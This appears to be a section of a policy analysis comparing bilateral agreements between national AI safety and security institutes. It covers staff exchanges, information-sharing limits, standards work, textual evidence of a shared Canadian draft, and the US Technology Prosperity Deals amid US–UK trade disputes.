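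The US Department of Commerce, the UK institute and the law firm Faegre Drinker all made the staff exchanges in the 2024 memorandum sound more certain than they were. The UK institute wrote in *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* that the agreement would "enable expert talent transfers". Faegre Drinker (2024) wrote that cooperation would include "researcher secondments between the institutes". Neither account is evidence that the two governments had settled the terms of a placement.

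The US–UK *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (White House, 2025) lists "exchanging talent between the Institutes" as one way to advance the two countries' partnership. In the other published texts, governments say only that they will explore or facilitate exchanges. The US suspended the deal three months after the signing, and no published account identifies anyone who moved between the two institutes because of it.

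The Americans do not seem to have offered staff exchanges to every partner. The US–UK and US–Japan deals describe the institutes' work in very similar sentences, which both mention best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and a better understanding of advanced models. But the US–UK sentence ends with the exchange of talent, while the US–Japan sentence ends with the use of AI in particular industries. The drafters seem to have worked from the same template, so they probably left exchanges out of the US–Japan deal on purpose. Neither government has explained why. Security may be one reason, since the US–UK text calls the two countries each other's "most trusted security and defense partners" and the US–Japan text has no equivalent phrase.

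The US and South Korea agreed to exchange people, but apparently not between their institutes. According to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025), they agreed to support basic research and personnel exchanges. The newspaper added that this eased South Korean concern about being designated a "sensitive country" by the US, a label that can bring extra checks on visiting scientists. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* places exchanges under quantum technology and basic research, and links the institutes only through metrology and standards. The White House summary lists the same two tasks for the institutes.

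Australia and Canada made exchanges optional in their signed text. Cooperation "may include" exchanges of talent between the two countries, including between their institutes and between non-governmental organisations, so a university researcher's visit could fit the clause. Ayres and Charlton wrote more definitely that the two countries "will exchange talent".

Canada's memorandum with South Korea closely resembles the Australian one, but the release carried by Canada NewsWire does not mention exchanges. It includes a promise of "regular consultations" between the institutes instead. Officials may have dropped the exchange clause, or the press office may have left it out of the release.

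### Agreements signed before an institute was running

Several governments signed agreements before one of the partner institutes was ready to lend or receive staff. When the US and UK signed their memorandum in April 2024, the US institute was "still in its initial stages", according to Faegre Drinker. Canada had no institute when it announced its partnership with the UK.

Australia twice made agreements while its institute was still being set up. When it announced its memorandum with Canada, the institute was due to open in the first half of 2026, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. On 25 May, the day of the UK–Australia signing, the department wrote that the institute was "currently being established". Australia had few if any testers to send abroad at that point, which may be why its overview did not mention exchanges.

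The UK also issued a joint statement on AI security with Germany, which was still planning a national AI safety body at the time, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*.

A government that signs early, while it is still designing its institute, can ask an established partner how it hires testers, protects confidential models and chooses what to evaluate. New recruits could also train with the partner before their own institute opens. The established institute would do most of the teaching for the first year or two, so it would need some other benefit to justify the effort, such as gaining a partner able to share later work.

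The UK and Canada were still only "exploring" exchanges in October 2026. The Canadian institute was almost two years old by then, so a late start cannot explain the delay. Part of the reason may be how Canada organises its research. CIFAR runs one of the institute's two research streams, and the National Research Council of Canada, a government research agency, leads the other. Many of the people doing the institute's research may therefore work for universities or other public bodies, and an exchange limited to the institute's own employees would exclude them.

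## Information sharing, standards and the change in American aims

Institutes that cannot spare staff can still send each other information. In 2024 the US and UK institutes intended to share it "across the breadth of their activities", but only as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allowed. Later partners have dealt with those limits in different ways. The US now wants these partnerships to focus less on the risks of advanced AI and more on measuring, adopting and exporting it.

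### What institutes can share

Test methods are the easiest to share, because an institute usually controls the code and questions its staff have written, and a partner can run them on any model it can access. Results are harder to share, because a score on an unreleased model reveals something about a company's product that its competitors don't yet know. A partner government may most need a warning that a new model can, for example, break into banking software, but the details could help an attacker, so officials may classify them.

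Contracts with developers can permit sharing as well as prevent it. When the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration with" the UK institute, according to NIST. The companies presumably accepted that British testers would see at least some of the American findings.

The Australia–Canada memorandum has the most detailed public rules on sharing information. In the text from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, each country is to keep confidential whatever the other supplies, including in conversation between officials. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the recipient already had or worked out independently, or that the supplier has agreed in writing to release. A government that wants to pass on confidential material will "seek to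 provide reasonable notice" to the other, but does not need its consent. A developer that had shown Canada an unreleased model might well want a stricter promise before Canada told Australia about it.

Unlike the US and UK, the two countries did not list contracts among the limits on information sharing. This probably makes little difference, since an institute must still honour its contracts with companies.

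The UK and Singapore also expected ownership to be a problem. Their agreement covers "frameworks around information sharing and intellectual property rights", according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. One likely reason is that Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. If a British civil servant and a Singaporean academic wrote a test together, their employers might have different rules about who owned it. The ministry gave no details of the frameworks, so the two sides may have agreed only to work them out later.

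### Five Eyes channels

The UK and Canada went further in their October 2026 renewal. According to the Cabinet Office, they plan to share more information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) have long exchanged secret material. An institute that uses their channels does not have to build its own secure system or negotiate new rules for handling secrets.

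Australia and Canada are members, so they could exchange classified findings in the same way, even though their memorandum does not authorise it. Singapore, Japan and South Korea are outside the group. An institute with a serious warning might therefore send full details to some partners and only a general description to others.

These channels help the UK and Canadian institutes share government secrets, but they do not help when a company's contract forbids the UK institute to disclose a result. Because the reports are secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the institutes use the channels at all.

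### Standards and guidelines

A testing standard sets out how to measure something so that different laboratories can compare their results. The US and UK also had in mind standards for the "development, deployment, and use" of frontier models, which could cover much more, such as what a company should do before releasing a model.

Most later partners have focused on evaluation. Australia and Canada may coordinate work on guidelines and standards for evaluating AI. The UK and Singapore planned to collaborate on "international AI safety standards and protocols", possibly through the International Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentions best practices for testing, but not standards, in its overview of the memorandum with the UK.

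The 2026 UK–Canada renewal is broader because it covers security practices as well as tests. The two governments want interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Recognition could mean that a company that follows an approved practice in one country would not have to prove its compliance again in the other. The Cabinet Office did not name any practices or set a deadline.

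National standards bodies have begun similar work without the US. The five-way memorandum of June 2026 covers "pre-standardization". Hong (2026), in *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations, Including UK and Australia*, explains this as defining technical concepts, testing methods and ways of checking compliance before anyone drafts the full standard. All five countries have also signed at least one of the bilateral AI safety agreements. Jhoo presents the pact as an attempt to gain more say in international AI rules amid US–China rivalry.

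### A possible Canadian draft

The Australia–Canada and Canada–South Korea memoranda have more in common than their clause on exchanging information. The table compares the signed Australia–Canada text with the Canadian government release carried by Canada NewsWire and with the UK government's summary of the US–UK memorandum.

| Subject | Australia–Canada (full text) | Canada–South Korea (press release) | US–UK (summary) |
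|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations" | The same words, plus "frameworks and guidelines" | "across the breadth of their activities" |
| Standards | "internationally recognised and interoperable guidelines and standards" | The same words in Canadian spelling | "international standards for AI safety testing" |
| AI-generated content | "significantly modified or generated by AI" | "generated or significantly modified by AI" | Not mentioned |
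| Measurement | "tools, methods, and frameworks" for testing across the life cycle | "tools, methods and frameworks" for testing from development to deployment | "methodologies, infrastructures and processes" |
| Reducing risks | "technical safeguards, tools, or oversight methodologies" | "technical safeguards, specialized oversight tools and new risk management methodologies" | Not mentioned |

Both Canadian agreements also cover the subjects in the same order. Two groups of officials would be unlikely to arrive at the whole sequence independently, even if both chose to mention safeguards or standards. Canada is the only country that signed both agreements, so the obvious explanation is that both drew on a Canadian draft.

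The agreements differ in how much the partners promised. Australia and Canada may "conduct joint studies" of AI-generated content, while under the later agreement the Canadian and South Korean institutes will share expertise on it. On measurement, Australia and Canada may carry out joint research, and the Canadian and South Korean institutes will "explore opportunities". South Korean negotiators may have wanted softer commitments, or a Canadian press officer may have paraphrased firmer ones.

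No full text of the Canada–South Korea memorandum is known, so the idea is hard to test directly. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources copied the clause on information into its short account of the memorandum with Canada, changing only "methodologies" to "methods". The Canadian release may well follow the memorandum with South Korea just as closely.

Other agreements give mixed support. The wording does not seem to be a standard Australian form, since Australia's AI memorandum with Singapore, published by its foreign ministry, DFAT, deals instead with links between start-ups, business adoption of AI and the effects of automation on workers. Canada does not seem to use the wording everywhere either. The announcement of its 2026 renewal with the UK mentions neither AI-generated content nor measurement science, perhaps because British officials drafted the announcement.

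Canadian officials could have picked up the American terms "synthetic content" and "measurement science" from US documents without copying the US–UK memorandum. President Biden's executive order on AI defined synthetic content as information "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI", as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. "Measurement science" is an old phrase at NIST, which has worked on the subject for more than 120 years.

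The clause on AI-generated content probably grew out of work that Canada and Australia had done together. According to the catalogue entry for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, the two countries' industry departments jointly issued the International Network's agenda on the subject. Their memorandum also refers to "our previous research collaboration" on it. Canada most likely agreed a text with Australia, whose officials may have written part of it, and then adapted it for South Korea. South Korean officials could also have read the text, since Australia published it four months before South Korea's own memorandum was announced.

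### American aims in the Technology Prosperity Deals

In 2024 the US and UK wanted other countries to join them "to promote AI safety and manage frontier AI risks". The Trump administration and its partners described the institutes' purpose differently in the Technology Prosperity Deals of 2025. In the deal with the UK, the two countries' institutes have a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", mainly through metrology, standards and the study of advanced models. The word "safety" appears only once in the White House text, in the section on nuclear energy.

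That text refers to "advancing" the institutes' partnership. The White House's announcement of the deal, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, used a stronger phrase, "strengthens and refocuses". A month later, the signed text of the deal with Japan included the idea of refocusing.

The Japanese deal is also more commercial. The institutes are to work on "industry standards" and study "sector-specific applications to drive continued AI adoption", according to the text from Japan's Cabinet Office. This might mean measuring how well a model reads medical scans rather than whether it could help someone make a weapon. The deal still includes work on understanding advanced models.

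Less is public about the deal with South Korea. The two governments issued a joint statement on it on 29 October 2025 (Office of the Federal Register, *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). The White House described the institutes' work under the deal as "metrology and standards innovation". Digital Watch also lists "safety standards" among the deal's plans for AI, so the partners did not drop the word "safety" everywhere.

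All three deals promote AI exports. The US and UK want to sell "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", and the deal between Japan and the US adds "related standards". A country that adopts a supplier's standards may find it easier to buy that supplier's products, so the institutes' technical work could help with sales. *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, suggests that the common standards and security rules could help the US and UK outpace China and restrict some Chinese companies in their markets.

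Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a political reason for working country by country. McKenzie reported that he said in Japan, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and added that the US wanted bilateral agreements instead.

### The trade dispute with the UK

The UK deal was the only one of the three known to depend on trade talks. The US suspended it in December 2025, reportedly because American officials were unhappy with British digital regulation and food standards, according to ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*. None of the reported reasons concerned testing AI models.

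Work resumed slowly. In February 2026 Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that officials had tentatively begun discussing nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion (Christy, 2026). The report did not mention the AI institutes. In June the British business secretary, Peter Kyle, still presented the deal as a success. He said that it had led to £300 billion of commercial activity and that the UK should seek something similar with the EU (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

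One of the main obstacles is Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. Many of the companies that pay it are American. After the US threatened tariffs of 100%, the UK signalled in August 2026 that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In late October, Kirkwood wrote that efforts to settle disputes over the tax and online safety rules were still stalled, and that companies had abandoned some of the investments linked to the deal.

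Ministers were also to set up a working group within six months of the deal taking effect and review progress within twelve. It is unclear whether either period has begun.

The South Korean deal has had an easier start. In February 2026, South Korea and the United States agreed to set up a working group to implement it, covering AI among other subjects, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026).

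### Whether the deals weakened the safety work

Critics can point to the stated purpose of the deals, since an institute whose mission is to promote innovation and adoption has less reason to publish findings that would deter customers. The deals also no longer include the promises to run a joint test and to seek other partners for managing frontier risks. The two governments put the UK clause inside a deal that depended on trade, which exposed at least that version of the partnership to disputes over food and taxes.

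Defenders of the later deals can argue that the institutes' work still serves safety. Metrology matters to safety because evaluators cannot show that a model is dangerous unless they can measure what it does. The emphasis on measurement was also not new, since NIST had described the US institute as a continuation of its measurement work in 2024, under Biden. The UK deal kept the study of advanced models, and its clause on exchanging talent is firmer than the one in the 2024 memorandum. An administration that distrusted AI regulation could have left the institutes out of the deals.

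The defenders' argument is more convincing for the UK than for Japan. Most of the technical work in the UK clause would have fitted into the 2024 memorandum, whereas studying applications to increase adoption is a different job. The wording doesn't determine what the institutes do in either case, because an institute can carry out dangerous-capability tests under the heading of metrology or spend all its time on product standards.

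The institute clauses of the three deals are not known to have produced any joint evaluation, standard or guide. Cole Donovan, the former White House official, told McKenzie that new cooperation of this kind could take years to produce anything tangible. The State Department had also closed the office that negotiated and oversaw thousands of international science agreements, which may slow the cooperation further.

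### The British move towards security

The UK also changed its language, most visibly when it renamed its institute in 2025. Its partnership with Canada covered the "science of AI safety" in 2024 and "AI security" in 2026. Its memorandum with Australia covers "safety and security", perhaps because the Australian institute has "safety" in its name and the British institute has "security".

British ministers use "security" mainly for threats, while the American deals pair "secure" with innovation. The UK's renewal with Canada refers to a joint call by the Five Eyes countries in June 2026 for organisations to act on cyber risks from AI. It also provides for regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, which is close to what the US and UK institutes planned to study in 2024. In its agreements, at least, the UK has therefore changed the label more than the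 technical work. Security was already a subject in 2024, when the US and UK included "AI safety and security" in the research clause of their memorandum.

The UK and the US have also begun to cooperate on AI through their defence departments. In September 2026 they announced a partnership between the British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's chief AI office, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership covers autonomous systems and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the two institutes have no evident role in it.
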